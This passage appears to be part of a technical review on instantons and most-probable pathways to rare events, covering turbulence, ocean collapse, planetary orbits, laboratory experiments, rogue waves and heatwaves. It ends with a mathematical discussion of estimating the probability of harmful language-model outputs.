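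A later paper, *Relevance of instantons in Burgers turbulence* (2014), compares probabilities instead of paths. It finds that earlier approximate formulas for steep gradients hold only in the very far tail, but that probabilities from numerically computed instantons agree with direct simulation over a wide range of gradients.

In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking for Extreme Vorticity and Strain*, Schorlepp, Grafke and colleagues (2021) studied the full equations of fluid motion in three dimensions. To find the instanton, they adjusted the force on a grid of more than a billion points in space and time. They then ran 10,000 direct simulations and looked for places where the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid rotates, was within 1% of 60 in their units. They found about 8,400 such events, nearly one per simulation, so the event is rare at any given point but not in the box as a whole.

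Each event was shifted and rotated into the same position and averaged around its axis. The result agreed closely with the instanton, a vortex tube with a swirl. Strain is the rate at which the fluid stretches along an axis, so a negative value means compression. An average of about 5,100 events with a strain of −25 also agreed with its instanton, a pair of colliding vortex rings.

Averaging around the axis makes any result symmetric, so this comparison couldn't have revealed an asymmetric pathway. That doesn't matter at these values, because the computed instantons are still symmetric. Above a vorticity of about 85, an asymmetric vortex tube has a lower action than the symmetric one. For positive strain, the change comes at about 14, above which a thin vortex sheet has a lower action than a pair of contracting rings. The search also found a third configuration, with four-part symmetry, but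 its action is higher than the sheet's.

Schorlepp and colleagues compared calculated probabilities of large positive strain with simulations. The probability calculated from the symmetric rings falls much too steeply as the strain increases, while the one calculated from the vortex sheet has a slope that agrees with the simulations. This tests only the exponent, because the theory at this level does not determine the height of the curve. Still, it shows that assuming a natural-looking symmetry can lead to a severe underestimate of the risk.

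These flows are only weakly turbulent. In the least turbulent one, the instanton gives the right probabilities for both common and rare strains. In the other two, it does so only in the tails. For strongly turbulent flows, Schorlepp and colleagues expect the instanton to dominate only for events too rare to sample by direct simulation.

### Transitions between jets

Jupiter's coloured bands follow jets of wind that blow alternately east and west. The jets have been stable for centuries, but around 1940 the planet lost one. Bouchet, Rolland and Simonnet (2018), in *A rare event algorithm links transitions in turbulent flows with activated nucleations*, studied such changes in the simplest model that produces jets. The model can settle into a state with two or three alternating jets. A direct simulation of about a million eddy turnover times contained five transitions in each direction, while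 splitting produced thousands. The table gives the time needed to produce 1,000 transitions on 200 processors. A smaller α means weaker noise.

| α | Splitting | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 1.0 days | 15 days |
| 0.0009 | 1.4 days | 210 days |
| 0.0006 | 2.2 days | about 51 years |
| 0.00045 | 3.4 days | about 2,050 years |

To compare the transitions, Bouchet and colleagues described the flow by three numbers, the strengths of the wave patterns with two, three and four bands. In the space of these numbers, 80% of the transitions from two jets to three stayed inside a narrow tube, and 80% of the reverse transitions stayed inside a different narrow tube, as expected out of equilibrium. New jets always formed at the edge of a westward jet, and jets always merged at the edge of an eastward one. The average waiting time grew roughly exponentially with 1/α.

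The three numbers stay the same if the whole pattern shifts north or south, so two transitions in which a new jet forms at different latitudes count as the same path. The Burgers comparison similarly ignored where the front formed. A description that included latitude could show several pathways.

Bouchet and colleagues interpret the tubes as evidence for instantons, but they didn't compare them with a computed path of least action. In a longer study of the same model, *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), the researchers say they assume the tubes would shrink to a single path as the noise weakens. They also find that transitions in the two directions pass through different saddles.

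### A flow that looks as if it has an instanton

That assumption can fail. *Does rare, noise-induced, bypass transition in plane Couette flow bypass instantons?* (Rolland, 2024) used splitting to study fluid between two walls moving in opposite directions. The smooth flow is stable, but a random force can occasionally push it into turbulence. In small domains, the sampled transitions had several features that usually accompany an instanton. Their paths were concentrated, the waiting time grew exponentially as the force weakened, and their durations followed the expected distribution.

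Rolland then ran further simulations from states along the sampled paths to find where the flow crossed from the smooth side to the turbulent side. An instanton would pass close to the saddle on this boundary, but the sampled paths did not. As the force weakened, the paths did not narrow around one path but moved gradually to a different part of the space of flows. Rolland suggests that they might join an instanton at forces so weak that the waiting times would be extremely long.

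A narrow tube of paths and exponential waiting times, which are the main evidence for the jets, are therefore not enough to show that the path of least action dominates. The strongest evidence is a direct comparison with a computed instanton. A weaker test is to check that the paths keep narrowing around the same route as the noise weakens.

The path can also depend on how the noise enters, because the action depends on the structure of the noise. In Rolland's simulations, the random force acts only on small scales, not on the large scales to which the flow responds most strongly. A different force could produce a different path.

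### Collapse of an ocean current

Esclapez and colleagues made such a direct comparison in 2026. They used a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and could collapse into a much weaker state. The model has about 10,000 variables, covers only latitude and depth, and receives random amounts of fresh water at the surface. Earlier work had computed the instanton for the same model and the same kind of noise.

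Depending on the noise strength, the probability of collapse within a fixed time ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. For each strength, Esclapez and colleagues ran the splitting algorithm 100 times with 25 simulations each. They then compared the average path with the instanton, using a small set of flow patterns that captures 98% of the variation.

The two paths meet near the saddle and stay close together as the circulation settles into its collapsed state. Before the saddle, they differ considerably because the instanton makes a circular detour that the sampled average does not. The average path changed only moderately as the noise weakened, so it still lacks the detour when collapse is extremely rare.

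The instanton and the typical path agree beyond the saddle, where the path is easier to predict because the system no longer needs help from the noise. They differ during the climb to the saddle, which determines the probability. Esclapez and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the finite noise. At finite noise, the chance of staying near a path depends not only on the action but also on whether the drift pulls neighbouring paths together or spreads them apart.

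### Mercury's orbit

The planets' motion is chaotic, and over long times chaos can resemble noise. The earlier definition of the action doesn't apply directly, though, because planets move without appreciable noise. According to *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), Mercury's orbit became much more elongated in 1% of 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, often leading to a collision. The usual trigger is a resonance, in which Mercury's orbit comes to rotate at the same slow rate as Jupiter's.

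*Instantons for the destabilization of the inner Solar System* (Woillez and Bouchet, 2019) uses a simplified model in which Mercury moves under the influence of the other planets, whose motion is prescribed. In this model, a slowly changing quantity related to the energy of Mercury's orbit behaves like Brownian motion over hundreds of millions of years. The orbit becomes unstable when this quantity falls to a threshold, and the most likely path to the threshold in a given time is again a straight line.

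To test this, they collected the simulations in which the orbit became unstable after 445 million years. The average and spread of the slow quantity closely matched the Brownian prediction, apart from a small difference early on.

The event is only moderately rare, however. The exponential factor for 445 million years is about 3%, and paths vary widely around the straight-line instanton. By Woillez and Bouchet's formula, paths that reach the threshold on time still have an average of 57% of the distance left halfway through that time, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 50% for the straight line. The good agreement is therefore with the whole Brownian model, including its spread, rather than with the instanton alone.

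One parameter, the speed at which the slow quantity spreads, was fitted to the simulated distribution of times at which the orbit became unstable. A rough theoretical estimate gives three quarters of the fitted value, but a longer calculation in the appendix gives about twelve times as much. The test therefore supports the form of the Brownian model better than it supports the theory used to calculate this parameter.

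Simulations of all the planets show more varied outcomes. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022), which also considers the weak effects of passing stars, describes 30 simulations that ended in a collision or the loss of a planet. In 24 of them, Mercury collided with Venus, and each time Mercury's resonance with Jupiter came first. In the other six, Earth collided with Mars once, Uranus and Neptune each escaped twice, and Mercury escaped once. One mechanism thus accounts for at least 80% of the instabilities, but studying it alone would miss the escapes of Uranus and Neptune.

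The later stages can vary even more. In one of the 2,501 earlier simulations, Mercury's elongated orbit disturbed the orbits of the other inner planets. In 201 further simulations that began close to this case, Mars collided with Earth 29 times, Venus collided with Earth 18 times, Mercury hit Earth once, and Mars left the Solar System 5 times. These outcomes count as one pathway if the description stops at Mercury's orbit, but as several if it includes what happened afterwards.

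### Whether the sampler finds every pathway

A sampler that makes no assumptions about the dominant paths can still miss one of them. Suppose we use transition path sampling to study the earlier event of at least 70 or at most 30 heads in 100 tosses, starting from a run with 70 heads. The sampler can reach the low pathway only by repeating nearly all the tosses and getting at most 30 heads by chance, which happens less than once in 400,000 moves. After 10,000 moves, the sampled paths would almost certainly all have many heads, and from their average we would wrongly conclude that this is the only pathway. Starting from several different paths would fix this, but we would need to know of those paths already.

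Splitting starts with independent runs, which helps, but it then discards the runs with the lowest scores. If the score is the number of heads, runs with few heads are discarded first. The estimate is correct on average only if every state in which the event has happened scores higher than every state in which it has not. Counting only heads breaks this rule for the low pathway, so repeating the calculation would not correct the estimate.

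Esclapez and colleagues check for separate pathways by dividing the sampled states into groups with similar scores, testing whether each group splits into two well-separated clusters, and following any such clusters separately. They found only one pathway in the ocean model. The check can only find pathways that the sampler has visited, and copying runs makes those pathways less varied. After many replacements, all 25 runs may descend from one original run and share its early history, so they provide much less independent evidence than 25 separate transitions.

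Sometimes all the remaining runs get stuck at the same score, and the algorithm stops without reaching the event. This counts as an estimated probability of zero. With the simplest score, the strength of the northern circulation, the running average of the estimates at intermediate noise stayed close to zero for most of the first 60 repetitions. Then a couple of repetitions with high estimates raised it sharply. As with the rogue trajectories in importance sampling, discarding these results as outliers would have left an estimate close to zero.

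## What laboratory measurements and observed extremes show

Unlike a simulation, a real device follows the model's equations only roughly, so a measurement also tests whether a dominant pathway survives the device's imperfections. For a long time physicists weren't sure they could observe such a pathway, because the theory describes a limit in which the event never happens.

Dykman, McClintock and colleagues (1992), in *Optimal paths and the prehistory problem for large fluctuations in noise-driven systems*, found a way to trace the path to a rare event. They wait until a fluctuating system reaches a chosen remote value, note where it was at each earlier moment, and repeat this many times. This gives the prehistory distribution, the probability of each earlier position given the later arrival. For the linear process from earlier, it is a bell curve centred on aeᵗ. *Distribution of Fluctuational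 Paths in Noise-Driven Systems* (2008) adds the condition that the system must have been fluctuating around its stable state for much longer than it takes to relax. With weak noise, the distribution should then have a narrow ridge along the instanton, which this literature calls the optimal path. Dykman and colleagues report that their measured distribution agrees with the theory.

### Electronic circuits

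The early measurements used electronic circuits built from amplifiers and multipliers so that a voltage x obeyed a chosen equation, with a noise generator supplying the random force. In *Analogue experiments on irreversibility of classical fluctuations*, Luchinsky and McClintock (1997) monitored such voltages until they reached a preset value, then saved the path to that value and the path back. They typically collected data for weeks but don't report the number of events.

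One circuit had the drift x − x³, the double well from earlier. Starting from the valley at −1, the voltage occasionally reached −0.1 and then returned. The ridge of the distribution followed the predicted path, and the path out was the mirror image in time of the path back, as expected in equilibrium.

The noise came from outside the circuit, so Luchinsky and McClintock could record it too and test a prediction that the path alone can't. On the way up, the noise should be twice as strong as the drift, with a maximum of 0.77 at x = −0.58, and on the way down it should be zero. In transitions from one valley to the other, the averaged noise followed the predicted curve during the climb and was zero within experimental error during the descent. These transitions were the rarest events in the study, and Luchinsky and McClintock describe the statistics as relatively poor.

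They then added a periodic force, which took the circuit out of equilibrium. The path out was no longer the reverse of the path back, and both matched the calculated paths. In *Large Fluctuations in a Periodically Driven Dynamical System*, Dykman, Smelyanskiy and colleagues (1998) studied the same kind of oscillator by examining its prehistory.

Another circuit reproduced the Maier–Stein model, with the non-equilibrium force well above the value at which the straight route stops being the most likely. Luchinsky and McClintock chose a target on the symmetry axis, where two routes should be equally likely. The voltages reached it by two curved routes, one on each side of the axis, and returned by a single route.

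The agreement shows that a theory for vanishing noise can predict the paths at a noise level where the events still happen. It isn't evidence that any natural system obeys these equations, because the circuits were wired to obey them.

For the linear process, the spread of the distribution grows steadily as we look further back from the arrival, until it reaches its resting value. Arrayás, Casado and colleagues (1998), in *Dispersion of the Prehistory Distribution*, found that in other potentials the spread can grow and then shrink. In equilibrium, the histories that lead to a point look like relaxations from that point played backwards. A relaxation that starts near the top of a barrier first crosses a region where small differences grow, then one where they shrink. For paths that reach −0.1 in the double well, the weak-noise equations give a spread that peaks at nearly six times its resting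 value, around x = −0.6.

The bell curve is also only an approximation. In the simulations of *Nonstationary Optimal Paths and Tails of Prehistory Probability Density*, the distribution is Gaussian close to the ridge and strongly lopsided further out. *Optimal Fluctuations for Nonlinear Chemical Reaction Systems with General Rate Law* (2025) notes that the ridge itself moves away from the optimal path when there is too much noise. *Optimal Fluctuations for Discrete-time Markov Jump Processes* (2026) extends the description to systems that move in jumps and uses a law of large numbers to show that the histories concentrate on the optimal path.

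### A laser and a vibrating plate

In *Dynamics of Activated Escape, and Its Observation in a Semiconductor Laser*, Hales, Zhukov and colleagues (2000) studied a laser diode, a device not built to obey a particular equation. When a mirror sends some of the diode's light back into it, the light's intensity stays steady for a while, suddenly drops, and recovers. The researchers recorded the intensity every nanosecond and aligned 1,512 of these dropouts at the moment when the falling intensity reached a fixed level.

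The histories formed a distinct ridge, narrow just before the drop, wider a few nanoseconds earlier, and narrow again before that. This general shape is expected for a noisy escape over a barrier, which supports the view that noise causes the dropouts. But a simple one-variable model did not fit in detail. In that model, the spread should be greatest well inside the valley, but the measured spread peaked near the top of the barrier and had grown more than the model allows. Hales and colleagues concluded that the model is oversimplified. The dropouts were also not very rare, since the exponential factor in their estimated escape time is only about 20.

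*Paths of fluctuation induced switching* (Chan, Dykman and Stambaugh, 2008) reports the best-controlled measurement. The device was a silicon plate 3.5 micrometres thick, hanging from two thin rods that twisted as it rocked. The researchers varied the voltage on a nearby electrode at almost twice the plate's natural frequency of about 22 kilohertz. The plate then rocked at half the driving frequency, in one of two stable oscillations with the same size and opposite phase. Two numbers, X and Y, describe the size and phase of the rocking at any moment, so each switch between the oscillations is a path in the X–Y plane.

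Chan and colleagues added white noise to the driving voltage, strong enough to make the plate switch about every 10 seconds, compared with its relaxation time of about 1 second. They measured X and Y every 2 milliseconds and collected more than 6,500 switches in one direction. The plate lingers near the stable states for varying times, so the paths can't be lined up in time. They therefore mapped the paths in the X-Y plane and ignored their timing.

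The paths lay in a narrow tube that spirals out from one state to the saddle and on to the other. The centre of the tube matched the computed path without any fitted parameters, since the constants in the equation came from separate measurements of the plate's resonances. Cross-sections of the tube were bell curves, except near the saddle, where the plate slows down and wanders. The area under each cross-section was inversely proportional to the speed there, as expected if the same number of paths passes through every cross-section and the plate spends more time where it moves slowly.

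The climb to the saddle differed from both the noise-free return and the time-reversed path, as expected out of equilibrium. *Experimental metrics for detection of detailed balance violation* (2018) shows this kind of asymmetry by averaging whole loops that go out to a rare state and back.

*Switching path distribution in multi-dimensional systems* (2008), a longer account of the plate experiment, describes it as the first test of the most probable switching path in a system with several variables. The test leaves out the start and end of each path, where successive turns of the spiral overlap too much to tell apart. It also used only Gaussian noise. The switching mechanism is different in a similar device driven by random pulses, but *Poisson noise induced switching in driven micromechanical resonators* (2011) reports that the idea of a most probable path still applies.

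### Large waves in a tank

Describing a water surface takes far more numbers than the two needed for the plate. Sailors have long reported rogue waves, which are much higher than the waves around them, and oceanographers disagree about the cause. One theory is that many ordinary waves happen to arrive in step, and another is that high groups of waves draw in energy from their surroundings and grow even higher. Dematteis, Grafke and colleagues (2019) tested whether an instanton could describe waves formed in either way in *Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons*.

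The recordings came from a 270-metre wave tank in Norway. A machine at one end made waves with the mixture of frequencies found in the ocean, giving each frequency a fixed strength and a random phase. Nineteen probes along the tank measured the surface 40 times per second. The experiment covered three sea states, with five 25-minute recordings of each.

| Sea state | Nonlinear relative to linear energy | Crest height required | Events |
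|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-linear | 0.15 | 11 cm (4.0σ) | 78 |
| Intermediate | 1.13 | 14 cm (4.4σ) | 99 |
| Highly nonlinear | 2.23 | 18 cm (4.8σ) | 88 |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the surface height. An event is a crest above the required height at the probe 45 metres from the machine. Dematteis and colleagues lined up the crests in each sea state, followed each wave group back to the earlier probes, and calculated the average shape and the standard deviation around it.

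There were 78 events in the quasi-linear state, more than one would expect. In a Gaussian sea, about one crest in 3,000 reaches 4σ, which would give about two in the roughly 5,000 waves recorded. Real crests are sharper than Gaussian ones, but this raises the expected number only to about six. The reason for the excess isn't clear, so it is hard to say how rare these waves were.

### The computed wave

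To calculate the instanton, Dematteis and colleagues describe the waves by their envelope ψ, a smooth curve over the crests that also keeps track of the phase. For someone moving along with the wave group, it obeys the nonlinear Schrödinger equation,

∂ψ/∂x = −i(k₀/ω₀²) ∂²ψ/∂t² − 2i k₀³ |ψ|²ψ,

where x is the distance along the tank, and ω₀ and k₀ are the frequency and wavenumber of the strongest waves. The first term on the right spreads wave groups out, because different frequencies travel at different speeds. The second makes high groups contract and grow.

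The only randomness is in the signal at the wave machine. If ψ̂₀(ω) is the strength of frequency ω in that signal and C(ω) is its usual power, the cost of the signal is

½ ∫ |ψ̂₀(ω)|²/C(ω) dω.

A given strength is more probable at frequencies that are typically strong. The instanton is the wave that grows from the most probable signal that produces a crest of height z at the probe. The large parameter is z. The researchers found this signal numerically by adjusting 89 frequency components.

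Without the nonlinear term, we can solve the problem by hand. If component j has amplitude Aⱼ and variance Cⱼ, and all components are in phase at the crest, we minimise ½ΣAⱼ²/Cⱼ while keeping ΣAⱼ = z. The solution is Aⱼ = zCⱼ/σ², where σ² is the sum of the Cⱼ, so each component's amplitude is proportional to its usual power. The minimum value is z²/(2σ²), or 8 for a crest of 4σ. Over time, this wave has the shape of the ordinary sea's autocorrelation function, which measures how strongly the surface height at one moment is correlated with the height at another. Oceanographers already knew this result as the theory of quasi-determinism.

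### How close the measured waves came

In all three sea states, the average wave stayed close to the instanton from the probe at 10 metres to the one at 45 metres. The linear formula worked just as well in the quasi-linear state but failed in the highly nonlinear state, especially near the peak. Near that peak, the average wave and the instanton both took the shape of a Peregrine soliton, a solution of the nonlinear equation in which a single peak rises out of its surroundings and sinks back. Further upstream, the average wave no longer matched the soliton but stayed close to the instanton. The most likely way for a huge wave to form therefore depends on the sea state, and each state needs its own instanton.

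Dematteis and colleagues show the scatter only as a shaded band in their graphs, one standard deviation on each side of the average. They describe it as small, especially towards the end of the waves' growth. For linear waves, if the surface height at some moment has correlation ρ with the height at the peak, then, given a peak height z, its average is ρz and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ²). The scatter is thus zero at the peak and at most σ, a quarter of the height of a 4σ crest.

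In this formula, the average wave has the same shape for every z, so even small waves would match the instanton on average. This makes the agreement in the quasi-linear state weak evidence for a dominant pathway. Only the scatter relative to the height shrinks as the waves get higher. Lining up the waves by their peaks also guarantees a small scatter at the peak. The instanton also matched the waves well in two harder tests, the shape in the highly nonlinear state and the shape at the earlier probes, where nobody selected the waves by height.

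The predicted probabilities are less certain than the predicted shapes. In the rougher states, some of the highest waves broke, and the equation does not include breaking. Dematteis and colleagues compare probabilities for the intermediate state and find reasonable agreement in the tail, but they say breaking makes the accuracy hard to judge. The waves also travelled in only one direction, unlike those in the open sea.

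### Two heatwaves

Researchers cannot control the noise in the atmosphere or repeat a weather event. Galfi and Lucarini (2020), in *Fingerprinting Heatwaves and Cold Spells and Assessing Their Response to Climate Change*, used a detailed climate model to study the Russian heatwave of 2010. In 1,000 simulated years without industrial greenhouse gases, they found 20 periods in which a location west of Moscow was at least 4.5 °C warmer than normal over 30 days. They averaged the maps of temperature and air pressure over these periods and treated the result as an estimate of the instanton.

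The observed temperature map had a correlation of 0.54 with this average, and the 20 model heatwaves had correlations between 0.47 and 0.87. For the pressure pattern, the observed correlation was 0.29, at the bottom of the model range of 0.29 to 0.89. The comparison slightly favors the model heatwaves because each is part of the average. Even 20 unrelated maps would each have a correlation of about 0.22 with their own average. A severe Mongolian cold spell in 2010 fitted better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.64, both well inside the ranges for 24 model events.

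Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2022), in *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, applied the method to the heatwave that brought 49.6 °C to Lytton in Canada. They used 25 locations and averaged over 15 days. The heat was most unusual at six of them, in a band about 2,000 kilometres long. For each of the six, they compared the observed maps with the average of all model heatwaves at least as strong. At five locations, the correlation between the observed maps and this average was within the model's range. At the sixth, such heat occurs only once in 200 years in the model, which left about five events for comparison. These events resembled one another so closely that the observed heatwave fell outside their range.

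Lucarini and colleagues call the 2021 heatwave typical in the sense that, though rare among all weather, it resembles other heatwaves of this strength at these places. They conclude that the model has roughly one main way of producing such heatwaves. A clustering test supports this, as it found a single group of weather patterns for land locations and events rarer than once in 20 years. The resemblance was lost for milder events. It also depended on the location, since heatwaves centred on some neighbouring points came from different patterns.

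A pathway can stay the same while its probability changes. Adding 1.2 °C to the model's temperatures, as a rough allowance for global warming so far, cut the return time at the sixth location from 200 years to 22 but hardly changed the patterns of the selected heatwaves.

These studies test whether extreme events resemble one another, using averages over the whole period rather than the day-to-day weather. They don't compare the weather with a computed path of least action. All the simulated heatwaves come from one climate model. When Lucarini and colleagues looked at the hottest 7 days, the model had no event as strong as the one observed at one of the locations, perhaps because it can't reproduce some local process.

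### What one case can show, and what many can

If the 2021 heatwave's pattern had been unlike anything in the model's 1,000 years, the model would probably have been missing a pathway. The heatwave did resemble the model events, but that doesn't show how much of the real probability this pathway accounts for. If 30% of such heatwaves came about in some other way, a single observed one would still have a 70% chance of following the main pattern.

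Observing more events can put a tighter limit on the share of the probability that other pathways have. Suppose n independent events all followed the same pathway. If another pathway had a share s of the probability, the chance that none of the events followed it would be (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for s gives the largest share that the other pathway could plausibly have.

| Events | Number | Largest plausible share of a missed pathway |
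|---|---|---|
| One observed heatwave | 1 | 95% |
| Model heatwaves at one location | 20 | 14% |
| Waves in the roughest sea state | 88 | 3.3% |
| Switches of the vibrating plate | 6,500 | 0.05% |

These limits apply only if someone checks each event, or at least looks at the whole distribution of events, as Chan and colleagues did. Dematteis and colleagues mostly compared averages, and a pathway taken by 5% of the waves would barely change an average.

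Testing a predicted path requires more than many recorded events. The laser experiment recorded 1,512 dropouts and a clear ridge, but the noise came from inside the laser and the laser's equation was uncertain, so there was no reliable path to compare the ridge with. In the circuits, the plate and the tank, the experimenters produced the noise themselves and knew its strength, which they needed to calculate the action.

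Having few relevant variables also helps. Two numbers fully describe the plate's slow motion, so paths that coincide in the plane are the same. In the tank, the equation reduces the water's motion to an envelope with 89 components. For the atmosphere, Lucarini and colleagues compare maps of temperature and pressure, but dry soil also makes heatwaves more likely, and much of the region was in drought before June 2021. Heatwaves with similar maps could therefore have developed in different ways.

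## What the claim would mean for a neural network

In the experiments with circuits, the vibrating plate and the wave tank, the researchers knew where the randomness came from. A neural network can be random in three ways, and the probability of a harmful output means something different in each.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets. A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

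| What is random | What stays fixed | Possible large parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The inputs | Width or depth of the network |
| The inputs | The weights | Width of the network, or the number of queries |
| The tokens of the answer | The weights and the prompt | Length of the answer, or the inverse of the sampling temperature |

The risk from a model in use depends on randomness in both the inputs it receives and the tokens it samples. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries. Every prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, or one prompt in 10,000 might have a 1% chance and the others none. In the second case, what those few prompts have in common explains most of the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws the same distinction and reports that, for some prompts, a harmful answer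 appears only after 10,000 or more samples.

### Random weights

Nearly all the proved results concern networks with random weights, which is usually how networks start before training. In such a network, each unit in a layer adds up many independent contributions from the layer before, so the width (the number of units per layer) is a natural large parameter. As the width grows, the output for a fixed input approaches a normal distribution, and large deviation theory describes rare departures from this behavior.

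Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved what they believe is the first large deviation principle for convolutional networks. These are networks, often used for images, that apply the same local rule at every position. The large parameter n is proportional to the number of channels, the different features that the network computes at each position, and the number of inputs stays fixed. For a single output of size z√n, their rate function is the minimum over Q of

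z²/(2Q) + I(Q).

Here Q is the strength of the signal that reaches the last layer, and I(Q) measures how unlikely that strength is. An extreme output can come from a strong signal, unusual weights in the last layer, or both, and the minimum gives the most likely combination.

Fully connected networks are a special case. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n units that pass their signal on unchanged, and let Q be the strength of that signal, which equals 1 in a typical network. The probability of an unusual Q falls exponentially with n, at rate I(Q) = ½(Q − 1 − ln Q). For an output of z = 1, the lowest total rate is 0.377, at Q = 1.62. If the signal kept its typical strength, the output would have to come entirely from unusual last-layer weights, and the rate would be 0.5. With 100 units, the exponent is 37.7 instead of 50, so the normal approximation underestimates the probability by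 a factor of about 200,000, ignoring non-exponential factors. Random networks with such an output therefore have a dominant pathway, in which the hidden signal is stronger than usual.

*Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) proves a large deviation principle for the whole output function on a bounded set of inputs, not just for a few chosen inputs. The result covers networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Local Large Deviations for Linear-Region Growth in Random Piecewise-Linear Networks*, use depth as the large parameter. Each layer of their model folds an interval using a slightly irregular tent-shaped function, and they count the straight pieces in the resulting graph. They prove exponential upper bounds on the probability that this number grows unusually fast or slowly. The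 lower bounds don't match in general, so this is not yet a full large deviation principle.

None of these results covers a trained language model. Bassetti and colleagues come closest to training, with a Bayesian network that learns by giving more probability to weights that fit the data. They find that learning does not change the rate function, and interpret this as a sign of the limit's "laziness". The number of training examples stays fixed while the network widens, so the data change the probabilities by a factor that does not grow exponentially with n. But a language model's harmful outputs depend on what it has learned, so a limit in which learning leaves the exponent unchanged can't explain them. A company also releases one set of weights, so its users face the risk from that set rather than the average risk over all possible networks.

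### Random inputs

In *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, Winer and Hanin (2025) fix the weights of an untrained network and ask which inputs give an unusually low output. They start with input vectors of normally distributed numbers and tilt their distribution by exp(−β × output), so that a larger β selects lower outputs. They let the network's width and the number of input variables grow together.

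In a linear network, tilting just shifts the whole cloud of inputs in one direction. Winer and Hanin find that a single region of inputs also dominates in shallow networks with ReLU or tanh units, even though tanh networks can have other local minima. With sine units, there is one region up to β of about 4.5, but above that the inputs appear to fall into a few separate clouds. So whether an extreme output has one dominant pathway or several depends on the type of unit and, in the sine network, on how extreme the output is.

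These findings rest on numerical solutions of equations derived with the replica method, a non-rigorous method from the physics of disordered materials. For tanh networks of width 200, the predicted average output agreed well with simulations. This agreement supports the calculation, but it doesn't show whether real prompts, which are very different from random vectors, would also form a single region.

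For real prompts, a more practical large parameter is the number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They find that the highest elicitation probability rises predictably with the number of queries. This helps to forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the worst prompts all produce it in the same way.

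### Random tokens

For a fixed prompt, the length of the answer could serve as the large parameter. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) takes this approach for a simplified model and compares two ways to get answers with a higher reward, a score for how good an answer is. The first changes the model to raise the average reward while limiting the relative entropy from the original model. The second, best-of-N, draws N answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The two methods give nearly the same distribution of answers when answers are long and N grows exponentially with their length.

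We can see why by treating 100 tosses of a fair coin as an answer and the number of heads as its reward. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a relative entropy of 8.23 nats to the fair coin over 100 tosses, so N should be exp(8.23), or about 3,700. The best of 3,700 runs typically has about 68 heads, and its share of heads approaches 70% as the runs get longer and N increases correspondingly.

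A language model's output differs from a series of coin flips because each token depends on all those before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence holds when each token depends on the previous one and the reward is a sum of local contributions. Harm need not be such a sum either. If it depends on one early choice, such as whether to comply with a request, a longer answer is no less likely to be harmful, so length is not a large parameter for the event.

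The sampling temperature T gives a cleaner limit. The model computes a score for every token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). When T is small, a token whose score is g below the highest has a probability of about exp(−g/T). A whole answer has a probability of about exp(−G/T), where G is the sum of these gaps. This has the same form as the probability of a path in weak noise, with G as the action and T as the noise strength. If the answers have a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the Laplace principle applies. As T goes to zero, the harmful answer with the smallest G accounts for nearly all of the probability of harm, unless another harmful answer ties with it.

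This limit applies to a trained model, but models often run at T = 1, which is far from zero. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The natural logarithm of this count is 108, while a probability of one in a billion is about exp(−21). The number of harmful answers can therefore matter more than the gap of any one of them. Suppose one harmful answer has a total gap G of 12 and a million others each have a gap of 20, with each answer's probability approximated by exp(−G/T). The single answer then has 90% of the harmful probability at T = 0.5 but only 0.3% at T = 1.

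### The distribution of harmful answers

Even without a large parameter, we can write down exactly what harmful answers to a given prompt look like. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of answers given harm is

q(x) = p(x)h(x)/P(harm).

This is the ideal proposal for importance sampling. If harm is a matter of degree, h(x) can instead be the probability that a judge would call the answer harmful.

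We can also draw from q one token at a time. Let g be the probability that an unfinished answer will be harmful when complete. Conditioning on harm multiplies each next token's probability by g after the token divided by g before it, as in the Doob transform. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, one in 10,000 begins with "Sure", and one in 200 of the answers beginning with "Sure" is harmful. Then half of all harmful answers begin with "Sure", so this opening is 5,000 times as common among harmful answers as among all answers.

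As before, the difficulty is computing g, which Yang and colleagues note requires a sum over all possible continuations.

The formula for q holds for any model and any definition of harm, whether the model has one way of producing harmful answers or many. It therefore doesn't imply that harmful answers share a cause.

### Rewards and tilting

The most common methods for training a model on human preferences lead to a closely related distribution. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that two of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, have the same kind of objective as methods for sampling rare events. The aim is to find a distribution q that maximises

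E_q[r(x)] − λD(q||p),

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, and λ sets the penalty for departing from the original model p. To solve this, define the tilted distribution

p_r(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/λ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting p = Z p_r exp(−r/λ) into the relative entropy turns the objective into

λ ln Z − λD(q||p_r).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum value of zero when q = p_r. So the best distribution is the tilted one.

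If harmful answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, tilting multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(1/λ). If the original probability is one in a million, it rises to about 2% at λ = 0.1 and 99.8% at λ = 0.05. As λ goes to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the original distribution conditioned on the answer being harmful.

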